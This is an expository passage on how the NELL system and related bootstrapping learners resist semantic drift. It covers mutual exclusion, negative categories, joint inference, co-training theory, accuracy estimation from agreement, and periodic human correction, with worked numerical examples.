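Some errors satisfy every constraint. The relation between states and their capitals drifted to include any city in the state. Houston is not the capital of Texas, but it is a city and Texas is a state, so the pair passes the type check just as Austin and Texas do. Precision was 60 per cent with coupling and 70 per cent without, a difference too small to be conclusive with samples of 30. Carlson proposed a further constraint, that a state has only one capital, so a pattern that gives Texas several capitals must express some other relation.

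In the review of NELL's promotions after 100 rounds, a recurring cause of errors was that the ontology lacked closely related categories. For example, NELL classified "Klingon Language" as an ethnic group when the ontology had no category for natural languages. Unrelated categories don't help with such errors, since knowing that Houston is not an emotion does not keep it off a list of capitals. Carlson concluded that the most valuable negative examples are near misses, such as cities that are not capitals or football teams outside the NFL.

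The problem was still there years later. Mitchell and colleagues report that precision for NELL's 1,000 most confident entries was well above 95 per cent for rivers and body parts, but well below 50 per cent for "machine learning author". Many of the wrong entries were computer scientists in other fields, such as Robert Kraut, whose name appears in sentences and lists much like those that name machine-learning researchers. The ontology had no category for authors in those other fields, so nothing marked him as a negative example. Mitchell and colleagues thought adding a category for authors in human-computer interaction would help.

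A program that learns on its own can check whether its beliefs are consistent with each other and with what it reads, but not whether they are true. For example, a list of "countries" made up of regions, continents and planets is consistent if no other category contains those names.

### Stop categories and how to find them

Researchers had encountered the missing-neighbour problem before NELL. Mutual exclusion bootstrapping, which Murphy and Curran tested in 2007, makes categories compete for patterns as well as names. If two categories select the same pattern in one round, the program discards it permanently, whereas it ignores a shared name for that round only. This is much stricter than NELL's three-to-one rule, and it causes problems where categories overlap, as with "French", which is both a nationality and a language.

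Mutual exclusion works only if the right categories compete. Murphy and Curran therefore added stop categories, which the program learns only to keep their members out of the categories of interest. Stop categories raised accuracy for the first 50 names from 69 to 75 per cent, averaged over ten runs with the categories in random order. McIntosh and Curran list colours, foods and jewels among their stop categories in *Weighted Mutual Exclusion Bootstrapping for Domain Independent Lexicon and Template Acquisition*. A category for jewels can stop Ruby and Pearl from causing drift in a list of women's first names, as Iris and Rose did in the earlier example.

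Murphy and Curran's results for common nouns also resemble NELL's. Accuracy for the first 50 words averaged 44 per cent over 25 broad noun classes, compared with up to 78 per cent for single-word proper names. It was 96 per cent for food and 98 per cent for locations, but 12 per cent for "cognition", a vaguely bounded class whose members appear in all kinds of sentences. Adding neighbouring categories may not help much when even people would struggle to define a category's limits.

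Someone still has to choose which stop categories to add, usually by running the program, finding where it drifted, and trying again. McIntosh (2010), in *Unsupervised discovery of negative categories in lexicon bootstrapping*, notes that a biomedical expert spent about 15 days on this task in related work. She proposes a way to automate it, using the program that collected medical terms in ten categories.

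McIntosh's version keeps the terms that fail the program's drift test instead of throwing them away. Once it has at least 20, it groups them by the words that appear around them in the text. The five most similar terms become the seeds of a new negative category, which competes with the other categories from the next round on. The program can do this for each list separately or for all lists together, and doing both worked best.

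In its best run, the program created seven negative categories. One started from "aortas", "eyes", "legs", "mucosa" and "retinas", and another from "men", "offspring", "parents", "persons" and "relatives". Others covered animals, nationalities and micro-organisms. Several closely matched categories that human experts had chosen.

McIntosh compared the results with those of two experts who had each designed a set of negative categories by hand. The figures are average precision over the first 1,000 terms in each of the ten medical categories.

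| Negative categories | Precision |
|---|---|
| None | 68.6% |
| Found by the program during the run | 74.0% |
| Found by the program, then used from the start of a new run | 81.4% |
| Designed by the second expert | 77.8% |
| Designed by the first expert | 82.8% |

This is cleaner evidence for mutual exclusion than NELL's long run provides, because only the competing categories changed while the text, seeds, learning method and drift test stayed the same. The first expert's categories alone added 14 points. The choice of categories also mattered, with a five-point gap between the experts' results.

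Restarting made a large difference because a category found halfway through a run can't undo earlier damage. In one of McIntosh's tests, the program found its first negative category only in round 83 of 200. After a restart, the new categories compete from the first round. The list of cell types, for example, improved from 48 to 81 per cent, though tumours improved only from 40 to 48. The experts' categories were still better at preventing early errors. Precision for the first 200 terms was 85.2 per cent with the discovered categories and 90.5 per cent with the first expert's. That expert had chosen them after seeing how the lists drifted in their early stages.

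The advantage held on average over ten sets of random seeds. Mean precision for terms 801 to 1,000 was 58.5 per cent with no negative categories, 61.7 per cent with the first expert's and 70.8 per cent after a restart with the discovered ones. The method needs reliable early terms because it detects drift by comparing new terms with them. The drifted terms must also form a recognisable group. Computer scientists outside machine learning might be too similar to the correct entries for the test to reject them.

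### Judging many beliefs together

Constraints can also do harm when a program applies them one belief at a time. Jiang and colleagues point out that a wrong belief NELL had already promoted could block correct ones, even if the evidence for them was overwhelming.

Suppose that NELL has three candidates with the invented weights below, where a higher weight means more confidence.

| Candidate | Weight |
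|---|---|
| Bavaria is a country | 1.2 |
| Bavaria is a state or province | 0.9 |
| Munich is a city in the state of Bavaria | 0.8 |

A program that takes the strongest candidate first accepts Bavaria as a country. Mutual exclusion then rules out Bavaria as a state, and the type check rules out the fact about Munich. But the second and third candidates have a combined weight of 1.7, more than the first candidate's 1.2, so a program that considers all three at once can accept the two correct ones and drop the error.

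Jiang and colleagues did this with Markov logic, a method that assigns a probability to every possible combination of true and false facts:

P(x) = (1/Z) × exp(Σ wᵢ nᵢ(x))

Here x is one complete combination, wᵢ is the weight of rule or piece of evidence i, nᵢ(x) is the number of times x satisfies it, and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Constraints that must always hold have infinite weight, so any combination that breaks one has zero probability. In the example, the combination with two correct facts is exp(1.7 − 1.2) ≈ 1.6 times as probable as the one in which Bavaria is a country.

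They applied the method to NELL's knowledge base after 165 rounds, when it had over 943,000 candidates. Calculating with all of them at once was impractical, so they worked on one subject area at a time and included only facts within two steps of the ones they wanted to judge. They tested the method on 4,511 hand-labelled candidates from 23 predicates, mostly about sport. Recall is the share of the true candidates in this sample that the method accepted. The last column measures how well the method ranks true candidates above false ones, where 1 is a perfect score.

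| Method | Precision | Recall | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|
| NELL's own promotions | 80% | 58% | 0.765 |
| Recalibrated confidence, no constraints | 73% | 94% | 0.804 |
| The same with constraints | 74% | 95% | 0.874 |
| With constraints and pattern evidence trained on human labels | 84% | 84% | 0.899 |

NELL had rejected many true candidates, but the second row shows that most could be recovered without constraints. Jiang and colleagues used 9,887 further human labels to learn how far to trust NELL's confidence scores, and that alone raised recall from 58 to 94 per cent, though it lowered precision. Adding the constraints hardly changed how many true candidates the method accepted but clearly improved the ranking. A version with constraints and pattern evidence but no human labels also ranked candidates better than NELL did, scoring 0.840, although its precision was only 69 per cent.

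NELL did not adopt full joint inference. Mitchell and colleagues explain that in each round, the Knowledge Integrator examined only beliefs directly linked by a constraint to the one that had changed. For example, when it added a relation, it checked the types of both names but did not use the new relation to re-evaluate those types until a later round. Corrections could therefore spread only one step per round. In 2018, Mitchell and colleagues called the method in Pujara and colleagues' *Knowledge Graph Identification* (2013) a more effective solution and hoped to adopt it.

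Jiang and colleagues cleaned a single snapshot and did not return the result to NELL for further training. Their results show that joint inference can separate good beliefs from bad ones more accurately, but they did not measure how much it would have slowed the drift. The drift test for medical terms had worked far better during learning than afterwards, so the benefit of joint inference could have been quite different inside NELL's training loop.

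## Agreement between independent sources of evidence

Mutual exclusion and type checks can only reject an error that fits somewhere else in the ontology. NELL's third kind of coupling doesn't have this limit, because it requires classifiers that use different evidence about the same name to agree. If sentences suggest that North Africa is a country but no web list of countries includes it, the disagreement is evidence against classifying it as a country, even when the ontology has no category for regions.

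Mitchell and colleagues write the constraint as fᵢ(z) = fⱼ(z) for every noun phrase z, where fᵢ and fⱼ are two classifiers for the same category that use different views of z. By 2018, NELL had five or six views for each category: the spelling of the name, the words around it in stored web pages, the words around it in live search results, the lists and tables that contain it, an embedding learned by a neural network and, for visible things, pictures from an image search. Agreement between the classifiers is weaker evidence the more often they make the same mistakes.

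### When two errors coincide

Suppose two classifiers each get 10 per cent of a set of yes-or-no questions wrong. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, or 1 per cent, of the questions. If they always fail on the same questions, both are wrong on 10 per cent, and the second classifier adds no information. Carlson and colleagues therefore made it a design principle of NELL to look for modules with uncorrelated errors.

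A system that trains only on the answers both classifiers agree on will still train on some wrong ones. The table shows how many.

| Both wrong | Both give the same answer | Share of agreed answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent errors) | 82% | 1.2% |
| 5% | 90% | 5.6% |
| 10% (identical errors) | 100% | 10% |

The classifiers agree more often in each successive row, but the answers they agree on get worse. Two classifiers can agree often because both are accurate or because they make the same mistakes.

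### What co-training theory proves

Blum and Mitchell set out two conditions under which a second view lets a program learn from unlabelled data. Each view must be enough to determine the correct label by itself, and the views must be independent given that label. For their web pages, independence means that among course home pages, the words on a page don't help predict the words in the links pointing to it, and that the same holds among all other pages.

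The first condition alone lets labels spread between pages. If pages A and B have identical link text, they must have the same label, and if B and C contain identical words, they must have the same label too. One human label therefore determines the label of all three. NELL's names often break this condition. For example, the word "cookies" joins two groups that should be separate, so a correct label in one can spread to the other, where it is wrong.

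Blum and Mitchell proved that, when both conditions hold, a program can start from a weak rule in one view and reach any desired accuracy using only unlabelled data, provided its learning method can tolerate random errors in the labels. One of their examples of a weak rule is that a page containing the word "handouts" is a course home page.

An invented example shows why this works. Of 1,000 pages, 220 are course home pages. The word "handouts" appears on 100 pages, 60 of which are course home pages. A rule that marks every page containing the word therefore marks 27 per cent of the course pages (60 of 220) and 5 per cent of the others (40 of 780). It is a poor classifier because it misses nearly three quarters of the course pages. But if the views are independent given the label, the rule marks course pages 27 per cent of the time and other pages 5 per cent of the time, whatever the wording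 of their links. The wrong marks fall at random across the link wordings and average out, so with enough pages the program can work out which wordings belong to courses by counting how often each one leads to a marked page.

In semantic drift, a pattern like "live in X" keeps marking the same kinds of wrong name, so the wrong labels don't average out in this way.

Blum and Mitchell had doubts about the independence condition, although it seemed plausible at first because a page and the links to it usually have different authors. They remarked that their theorem could also be taken as evidence against it, since the condition makes learning so easy. If the condition held exactly, only four ways of labelling the pages would fit the unlabelled data: the correct one, its reverse, "yes" to everything and "no" to everything.

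Their experiment nevertheless gave good results on real pages. They took 1,051 pages from four computer science departments, set a quarter aside for testing, and gave the program three pages labelled as course pages and nine labelled as other pages. In each of 30 rounds, each classifier added its most confident positive label and its three most confident negative ones to the shared training set. The table gives error rates averaged over five random splits of the data. A program that always answered "no" would have been wrong 22 per cent of the time.

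| Classifier | Trained on 12 labelled pages | After co-training |
|---|---|---|
| Words on the page | 12.9% | 6.2% |
| Words in the links | 12.4% | 11.6% |
| Both combined | 11.1% | 5.0% |

The link classifier improved very little, perhaps because links contain few words. Blum and Mitchell also cautioned that they had tested only one data set and one category.

Their theorem doesn't tell the user of a trained system how accurate it is. Dasgupta, Littman and McAllester (2001), in *PAC Generalization Bounds for Co-training*, showed that, under the same independence condition, the rate of disagreement on unlabelled data limits the error rate. The simplest case has two classifiers with independent errors, each wrong less than half the time. They disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate is

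e₁(1 − e₂) + e₂(1 − e₁) = e₁ + e₂(1 − 2e₁)

Here e₁ and e₂ are the two error rates. Since e₁ is below a half, the last term can't be negative, so the disagreement rate is at least e₁. By the same argument, it is at least e₂. If two such classifiers disagree on 3 per cent of a very large sample, neither can have an error rate above 3 per cent.

The result of Dasgupta and colleagues also covers classifiers that sometimes give no answer, but it then limits the error only on the questions they answer. This gives some support to promoting only the most confident labels, as bootstrapping programs do. But agreement can't show which label belongs to which group, because two classifiers that both call every city a non-city agree perfectly. Settling that takes a few human labels. For one family of simple classifiers, *Efficient Co-Training of Linear Separators under Weak Dependence* (2017) presents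 a method that needs only one. Dasgupta and colleagues thought the independence condition was at best approximately true in practice.

### Weaker conditions and the growth of errors

*Co-Training and Expansion* (Balcan, Blum and Yang, 2004) replaced independence with a much weaker condition. At every stage, there must be enough examples that only one of the two classifiers confidently accepts, so that it can supply new labels to the other. Labels can then spread step by step through the whole category. However, the proof requires that the classifiers are never wrong when they are confident, and NELL's modules sometimes were.

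Balcan and colleagues therefore added a rough calculation of what happens when the two views conflict on a small share of examples, η. Let c be the share of a category's true members that the program has accepted, and o the share of non-members that it has wrongly accepted. In each round, both grow by the same rule, up to a limit of 1:

next c = c + ε × c(1 − c) + η × (the increase in o)

next o = o + ε × o(1 − o) + η × (the increase in c)

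The number ε sets how fast labels spread. The table applies the formulas with ε = 1 and η = 0.01. There are equal numbers of members and non-members, and at the start the program has accepted 2 per cent of the members and none of the non-members.

| Round | Members accepted | Non-members accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 48% | 1% | 97% |
| 8 | 99% | 12% | 89% |
| 10 | 100% | 39% | 72% |
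| 12 | 100% | 86% | 54% |

The views conflict on only one example in a hundred, and for several rounds the program looks very accurate. Errors spread as correct labels do, but they start later and from a much smaller base. Once the program has found nearly all the real members, only the errors can keep spreading. Simulations by Balcan and colleagues on artificial data broadly matched this prediction. Real categories usually have far more non-members than members, which makes the later rounds worse.

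On this account, a program should stop looking for members of a category once it has found nearly all of them. NELL had no good way to detect that point. Mitchell and colleagues report that it kept searching for countries after a year without a useful addition, and that it proposed "counter earth" and "asteroid ida" as planets.

### Requiring agreement in NELL

Carlson tested the agreement constraint with a program called the Meta-Bootstrap Learner. It runs the coupled text-pattern learner and the coupled list learner side by side and promotes a name only if both propose it. Its average precision for categories was 90 per cent, compared with 78 per cent for each learner alone.

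The combined program promoted 199 names per category, fewer than the 360 from text patterns and the 271 from web lists. At 90 per cent precision, roughly 180 of those names were correct and 20 wrong, compared with roughly 280 correct and 80 wrong for the text learner alone. Part of the 12-point gain in precision may come from promoting fewer names, as it did with mutual exclusion. Requiring agreement may also have helped, because the two learners use quite different material, and an odd phrase in a sentence has no obvious reason to appear in a web table as well.

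NELL's own rule was less strict, because a single module could promote a name if its confidence was high enough. Of the 242,453 beliefs from the first 67 days, about 139,000 (57 per cent) had support from more than one module. Nearly all the others came from the text-pattern learner alone (48,786) or the list learner alone (51,987). Carlson and colleagues saw this as general support for using modules with mostly independent errors. However, they estimated precision by period and by predicate but not by number of sources, so their figures don't show whether beliefs with several sources were more accurate.

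Some of that agreement was also weaker evidence than it appears. The word-shape classifier learned from the same list of beliefs as the other modules, so it shared the text-pattern learner's error about cookies. The six later views weren't fully independent either, because two of them used the words around a name, and NELL trained the neural network's numbers to fit its existing beliefs.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

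*Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Blum and Mitchell, 2014) showed how to calculate the error rates of several classifiers from how often they agree, without knowing any correct answers.

Two classifiers that answer a yes-or-no question agree if both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent, their agreement rate is

a₁₂ = (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂) + e₁e₂ = 1 − e₁ − e₂ + 2e₁e₂

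We can measure a₁₂, the rate at which two classifiers agree, on unlabelled data, but one equation can't determine their two unknown error rates. Adding a third classifier gives three pairs to compare, and so three equations, which is enough to solve for the three error rates.

Suppose that classifiers 1 and 2 agree on 74 per cent of names, 1 and 3 on 66 per cent, and 2 and 3 on 62 per cent. The equation is easier to solve in the form 2a₁₂ − 1 = (1 − 2e₁)(1 − 2e₂). Writing u for 1 − 2e, the three agreement rates give:

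- u₁u₂ = 2 × 0.74 − 1 = 0.48
- u₁u₃ = 2 × 0.66 − 1 = 0.32
- u₂u₃ = 2 × 0.62 − 1 = 0.24

Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives u₁² = 0.64, so u₁ = 0.8 and e₁ = 0.1. Then u₂ = 0.6 and u₃ = 0.4, so e₂ = 0.2 and e₃ = 0.3. The negative square root would give error rates of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, which produce the same agreement. The method rules this out by assuming every classifier does better than chance.

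Platanios and colleagues tested the idea on 15 NELL categories, with about 20,000 labelled names in each. They hid the labels, estimated the classifiers' error rates from their agreement, and then checked the estimates against the labels. The classifiers used the adjectives that occur with a name, the verbs that occur with it, other words and phrases around it, and its spelling.

The exact solution, applied to three of the classifiers, gave error rates that differed from the true ones by 0.028 on average. This is a large difference for categories such as birds and proteins, where the true rates were below 0.1, and some of the estimates were impossible values. On average, two classifiers were both wrong about nine times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. If each is wrong on 2 per cent of names, both are wrong on about 0.37 per cent, compared with 0.04 per cent under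 independence. Agreement is still useful evidence in that case, but much weaker than multiplying the error rates would suggest.

Platanios and colleagues then dropped the assumption that the classifiers' errors are independent. Four classifiers can form 11 groups of two or more, and each group has its own agreement rate. These 11 rates aren't enough to determine the 15 unknowns, which are the four individual error rates and the rate at which all members of each group are wrong together. Of the many solutions that fit the data, the method picks the one in which the errors are closest to independent. The average gap between the estimated and true error rates fell to 0.0049, and the method ranked the four classifiers correctly in every category. With only 50 unlabelled names per category, the average gap was 0.0082.

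The method did less well on a second task, in which classifiers used brain scans to identify which of two story passages a person was reading. Its estimates were off by an average of 0.044 with eight classifiers and 0.11 with four. *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data: A Probabilistic Logic Approach* (Platanios, Poon and colleagues, 2017) presents a later version that also uses logical constraints such as mutual exclusion. In 2018, Mitchell and colleagues still described this kind of self-evaluation as something they wanted to add to NELL.

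### Errors that leave no trace

If every classifier makes the same error, they agree just as they would if they were all right. Two versions of an example show how this affects the estimates. In both, the three classifiers have error rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 on nine tenths of the names and always agree on the remaining tenth. The shared answers on that tenth are all right in one version and all wrong in the other.

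| | Shared answers right | Shared answers wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement, 1 and 2 | 76.6% | 76.6% |
| Agreement, 1 and 3 | 69.4% | 69.4% |
| Agreement, 2 and 3 | 65.8% | 65.8% |
| True error, classifier 1 | 9% | 19% |
| True error, classifier 2 | 18% | 28% |
| True error, classifier 3 | 27% | 37% |

The exact solution gives error rates of about 10, 17 and 26 per cent in both cases, which is nearly right for the first case and about ten points too low for the second. The relaxed method can't distinguish the two cases either, because the agreement rate for all three classifiers together is also the same. It favours solutions with independent errors, and so favours the lower error rates. More unlabelled data would only make the estimates of the same agreement rates more precise.

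The method worked on the 15 NELL categories, which suggests that errors common to all four classifiers were rare there, and Platanios and colleagues did observe that the four seldom all failed at once. But the 15 included rivers and body parts, which NELL learned very well, and did not include baked goods or machine-learning authors, so the result is weak evidence about categories that drift.

Mitchell and colleagues describe an error that had entered NELL's training data. NELL correctly learned that "quarterback" and "first base" are positions in sports teams, but it also came to treat phrases ending in "layer" as positions, including "cloud layer". Some of these phrases name positions, but most don't, and NELL had no easy way to detect this. Training can make NELL's modules more consistent by teaching them all the same mistake.

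NELL's builders designed it to become more consistent over time, hoping it would also become more correct. Co-training theory supports that hope when the views are independent enough, but each round of training on shared beliefs can make the modules' errors less independent. Mitchell and colleagues called the 2014 method one step towards understanding the problem, and left open when a learner that grows more consistent is guaranteed to grow more correct.

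## Human correction every few weeks in NELL

NELL's constraints could make its beliefs more consistent, but they could not rule out a false belief that was consistent with the rest. In June 2010, people began rejecting such beliefs.

According to the project's own account from October of that year, preserved on the website History of Information, nobody corrected NELL's beliefs for the first six months, although a person still approved its learned rules. By then NELL had collected about a third of a million beliefs, and the team estimated that 71 per cent were correct. NELL had become much better at reading three quarters of its categories and relations, with precision between 90 and 99 per cent. It had become inaccurate on the remaining quarter, many of which had precision between 25 and 60 per cent. The team wrote that they were still trying to understand why.

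NELL's developers responded by spending about five minutes on each predicate every few weeks to check whether NELL was learning it fairly well. If it was not, they labelled the most blatant errors, and NELL trained on those labels along with its own. A spot test in July gave a precision of about 87 per cent.

Slides Mitchell and colleagues presented in October 2010 give a more exact schedule. The first review came after round 100, and others followed every ten rounds. The ontology then had 182 predicates, of which 45 needed major corrections. For each of these, the reviewers deleted everything NELL had promoted to the predicate after a chosen round, then labelled some negative examples. At five minutes per predicate, the first review would have taken about 15 hours. Carnegie Mellon University described the work as a few minutes every two weeks, which makes sense only for a single predicate.

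The slides use "emotion" as an example of a category that drifted. NELL's earliest entries included shame, guilt and regret, and its earliest patterns included "tears of X" and "heart filled with X". By round 100, the category had 2,636 entries and 490 patterns. The latest patterns included "other countries have expressed X" and "browser with JavaScript X", and the latest entries included "full support", "policy relevance" and "split personality". Anyone who reads such a list in order of promotion can see roughly where it went wrong and quickly delete everything after that point.

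### The rise from 71 to 87 per cent

The gain of 16 points within weeks is weaker evidence that the reviews worked than it looks, because the team did not keep an uncorrected copy of NELL running for comparison. At least three other explanations could account for much of the gain.

The simplest explanation is that deleting known errors raises the precision of a list even if the program learns nothing from the deletion. Carlson's thesis describes discards that removed about 82,000 of NELL's 345,000 beliefs. These appear to come from this first review, since they also followed round 100. The table shows how removing that many beliefs would change an initial precision of 71 per cent.

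| | Beliefs | Correct | Wrong | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the review | 345,000 | 245,000 | 100,000 | 71% |
| Afterwards, if every discarded belief was wrong | 263,000 | 245,000 | 18,000 | 93% |
| Afterwards, if one discarded belief in five was correct | 263,000 | 229,000 | 34,000 | 87% |

Deletion alone could therefore have produced the July figure, even if a fifth of the discarded beliefs were correct. The rise was thus possible without any improvement in NELL's learning. This calculation does not reconstruct the July knowledge base, because NELL also promoted new beliefs between the review and the spot test.

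The two figures may also be different kinds of average. The project's account gives 71 per cent as the precision of the beliefs NELL had added, which suggests that each belief counted equally. It gives 87 per cent as an average "over all categories and relations", which could mean that each predicate counted equally. Large, inaccurate categories lower the first kind of average much more than the second. If three quarters of the predicates were about 94.5 per cent precise in June and the rest about 42.5 per cent (the midpoints of the two ranges), the average over predicates was already near 82 per cent, and the gain would be about 5 points instead of 16. The slides plot both numbers on one graph of the knowledge base's precision, which suggests a single measure, but they don't define it.

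The ontology also grew, from 182 predicates at round 100 to 490 by mid-October, although the slides don't show how many of the new ones were there by July. A new predicate starts with correct seeds and plenty of easy facts, so it tends to raise average precision for a while. New categories can also supply negative examples to older ones. That would be a real improvement in NELL's learning, but it would come from mutual exclusion rather than human correction.

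Later results are better evidence for the reviews than the July test. In March 2011, after 216 rounds, the knowledge base held 533,000 beliefs, and Mitchell and colleagues estimated that about 85 per cent of them were correct. Precision had fallen from 90 to 71 per cent over the first 100 rounds, but it stayed close to 87 per cent over most of the next 116. The deletions of June 2010 can't explain this by themselves, because about half of the beliefs in March 2011 had been added after the first review. New predicates probably helped to pause the decline.

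The reviews contained NELL's errors but did not stop categories from drifting. About 25 per cent of predicates needed major correction in June 2010, between 25 and 35 per cent in October, and about 25 per cent in March 2011. Because the ontology had tripled in size, the number of predicates needing major correction rose from 45 to about 136.

The team could have properly tested the effect of the reviews by running three copies of NELL from round 100. In 2018, Mitchell and colleagues noted that NELL's state at any time depended entirely on its knowledge base, so copying the knowledge base would have been enough to start each run. One copy would have continued with reviews, and another would have run without them. In the third, the team would have deleted the errors without training on the negative labels. Comparing the three would have shown how much of the benefit came from a cleaner training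 set and how much from the negative labels.

### Seven years of feedback

Mitchell and colleagues report that NELL received 85,088 labels from people over its first 802 rounds, nearly all of them marking a belief as wrong. The labels averaged 1,467 a month, or 2.4 per predicate per month, with a large burst between rounds 100 and 177. Project members supplied most of the feedback for the first two years, and later most of it came from visitors to NELL's website and its Twitter followers.

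The total probably leaves out the most drastic intervention. After round 100, the collaborator discarded 76,000 category entries in bulk, nearly as many beliefs as people labelled over the first 802 rounds. The chart of feedback can't include these entries, because its axis ends at 30,000 labels per 78 rounds. The labels in the total seem few for a knowledge base of this size. Even if people had continued at the same average rate until July 2017, they would have supplied about one label for every 900 entries.

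To test whether NELL was learning to read better, the team took its knowledge base from 12 points between rounds 166 and 1,026. They trained NELL from scratch on each one and had it rank its 1,000 most confident new predictions for each of 31 predicates. People then judged a sample of about 11,000 predictions. Most of the 12 versions read the web from November 2014, so changes in the available text don't explain differences between those versions' results. The last two tests used the web from November 2015 and November 2016.

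The team scored the rankings by mean average precision, which is higher when a program places correct predictions near the top. For each predicate, we go down the list and average the precision so far at each correct item. If the first and third of three predictions are correct, the values are 1/1 and 2/3, and the average is 0.83. If the wrong prediction comes first, the values are 1/2 and 2/3, and the average falls to 0.58. The final score is the mean of these averages over all predicates.

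This score rose from 0.30 to 0.55, according to *Never-Ending Learning for Deep Understanding of Natural Language* (2017), Carnegie Mellon University's final report on a research contract for the US Air Force and the defence research agency DARPA. The score can't be compared with the earlier 71 and 87 per cent, because it measures a ranking of predictions, not the share of accepted beliefs that are correct.

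The team left out of the test every prediction that had ever received human feedback, so NELL could not improve its score merely by no longer repeating errors that people had marked. If anything, this made the early versions look better than they were, because they were the most likely to repeat such errors. The rise in NELL's score is therefore good evidence that it got better at judging names and facts that nobody had corrected.

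The curve is much weaker evidence about the reviews, because it has no point from before they began. Mitchell and colleagues describe the 12 versions as spanning the time since NELL's start in January 2010, but the first is from round 166. NELL was at round 160 on 18 October 2010, according to the slides. Bryan Kisiel of the NELL team gave round 180 as the latest on 20 December, in an online discussion started by Gerber (2010), *List of all relations and extraction patterns*. Round 166 therefore fell at least four months after the first review, when the largest correction had already been made. A test on the knowledge base from round 99 would have been far more informative.

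Between 2012 and 2017 the team also added a module that checks beliefs through live web searches, another that learns numerical representations of names, and better methods for inferring new beliefs. NELL's search for new relations added 62 to the ontology after a person filtered the proposals. Any of these changes could have raised the score.

However, Mitchell and colleagues point out that NELL's accuracy rose while human input fell. If NELL had depended on a steady supply of corrections, its accuracy should have fallen too. The improved modules may have taken over some of the work. Old labels also remained useful because NELL could train on them in every later round, and the total stock of labels grew even as fewer arrived each month. The accuracy curve can't distinguish between these explanations, but it is evidence against the idea that NELL needed an ever-growing amount of human help.

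### How much correction is enough

The small model of compounding errors can include reviews. Without them, an error share of e becomes a + b × e in the next round, where a stands for fresh errors and b for the rate at which existing errors produce new ones. Suppose that reviewers remove a share c of the errors every k rounds. Errors left over from one review multiply by b^k before the next, and a share 1 − c of them survives it. The reviews contain the growth only if

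(1 − c) × b^k < 1

If b is 1.1, errors grow without limit when nobody intervenes. Reviewers who work after every round must remove more than 9 per cent of the errors each time, because 1 − 1/1.1 is about 0.09. Reviewers who work every ten rounds must remove more than 61 per cent, because 1 − 1/1.1^10 is about 0.61. The two requirements are equivalent, since ten reviews that each remove 9 per cent together remove about 61 per cent of the original errors. Waiting longer is still worse, because the program trains on more errors in the meantime.

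The table shows the long-run result of a review every ten rounds when b is 1.1 and new errors arise at an invented rate of 1 per cent per round.

| Share of errors removed | Error share after a review | Error share before the next |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 100% |
| 70% | 22% | 72% |
| 80% | 7% | 33% |
| 90% | 2% | 22% |

If reviewers remove 60 per cent of the errors at each review, which is just below the threshold, errors accumulate until every label is wrong by the time the reviewers return. Removing 70 per cent stops the growth but still leaves a very poor training set for much of the time, so a schedule can satisfy the inequality and be of little practical use.

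If the earlier estimates are right, NELL's first review removed between two thirds and four fifths of its wrong beliefs, which would be enough when b is 1.1. For NELL as a whole, b may have been lower. In one fit of the model to the first 66 rounds, errors multiplied by 1.5 every 22 rounds, or by about 1.2 every ten. Reviewers would then need to remove only 17 per cent of the errors each time. This figure is an average, though, and a category like card games could have needed far more.

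In the model, reviewers can hold c constant, which is hard to do when their time is fixed. A reviewer who can mark 50 wrong entries in five minutes removes half the errors from a predicate that has 100, but only 5 per cent from one that has 1,000. Marking entries one at a time is therefore least effective in the categories that have drifted furthest. Deleting everything added after a certain round takes about as long for 1,000 errors as for 100, but it also removes any correct entries that NELL found after that round.

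Unlike deletion, negative examples can also lower a and b if they train the program to reject similar candidates. NELL's reviewers used both, which makes sense because with deletion alone the program would read the same sentences again and might accept the same names.

### Correcting patterns and rules

People can also correct the source of the errors. If a reviewer deletes "persistent cookies" from the baked goods category, the pattern "X are enabled in" can still add other browser terms. Rejecting the pattern stops it from adding any of them.

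Carlson and colleagues had suggested this in their 2010 paper. The pattern "X are enabled in", for example, would occur with only a few known baked goods. Either the pattern was bad, or it led to a group of baked goods NELL had not yet found. NELL could present such cases to a person, who could settle them in seconds. Researchers call this active learning, because the program selects the questions that people answer. Carlson and colleagues cited earlier work in which people labelled clues such as patterns much faster than individual examples. They planned to give NELL 10 to 15 minutes of human help a day.

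A person was already reviewing the rules NELL learned. In the first 67 days, the rule learner produced an average of 66.5 new rules each time it ran, and the reviewer approved 92 per cent. Only 12 per cent of the approved rules implied candidate beliefs that other rules had not, but those rules implied about 70 each, so rejecting one such bad rule can keep out dozens of errors.

The October 2010 slides include some of the rejected rules. One placed every basketball team in the NBA. NELL gave it a probability of 0.94 because the knowledge base contained 35 cases that supported it and none that contradicted it. Anyone who knows of a college basketball team can see that the rule is false. Another rule classified universities as basketball teams. Its probability was only 0.61, but it applied to 3,063 cases for which NELL had no answer, so one rejection dealt with thousands of doubtful candidates.

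The team looked for ways to get this kind of help from outsiders. In 2010 and 2011 they announced a trivia game called Polarity, in which NELL would select changes to its knowledge base for players to judge. Pedro and Hruschka proposed "conversing learning", which combines active learning with questions to people on social media. In 2018, Mitchell and colleagues were still exploring this approach as a way to let NELL's Twitter followers choose the most interesting of 86,000 proposed relations. Choosing what to learn differs from correcting errors, but it also lets one human decision affect many later beliefs.

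In *Diagnosing and Minimizing Semantic Drift in Iterative Bootstrapping Extraction*, Li, He and colleagues automated the search for the sources of error. They found that a small number of early entries, which they call drifting points, cause most of the drift. Some drifting points are correct but have two meanings, such as chicken, which is both an animal and a food. If a program has stored only the first meaning, the sentence "Common food from animals such as pork, beef, and chicken" may lead it to list pork as an animal. Other drifting points are wrong from the start, such as New York in a list of countries. In NELL, "cookies" would be an example of the first kind and "persistent cookies" of the second.

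Li and colleagues trained a classifier to find these entries. Its clues include whether an entry leads mostly to names that are rare in the category and whether it also belongs to a mutually exclusive category. If a drifting point is itself an error, the program can remove all the names it brought in. If it is correct but ambiguous, like "chicken", removing them all would also discard correct names it helped to find, such as "duck". In that case, the program compares the possible readings of each sentence and removes only the names that came from a wrong reading.

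On three large collections, this method removed about 90 per cent of the errors, and about 90 per cent of the items it removed were incorrect. In the model, removing 90 per cent of errors every ten rounds would contain their growth for any b below about 1.26. Li and colleagues warn that if the program mistakes a sound entry for a drifting point, it can discard many correct facts along with it. A person who wrongly rejects a good pattern would do similar damage.

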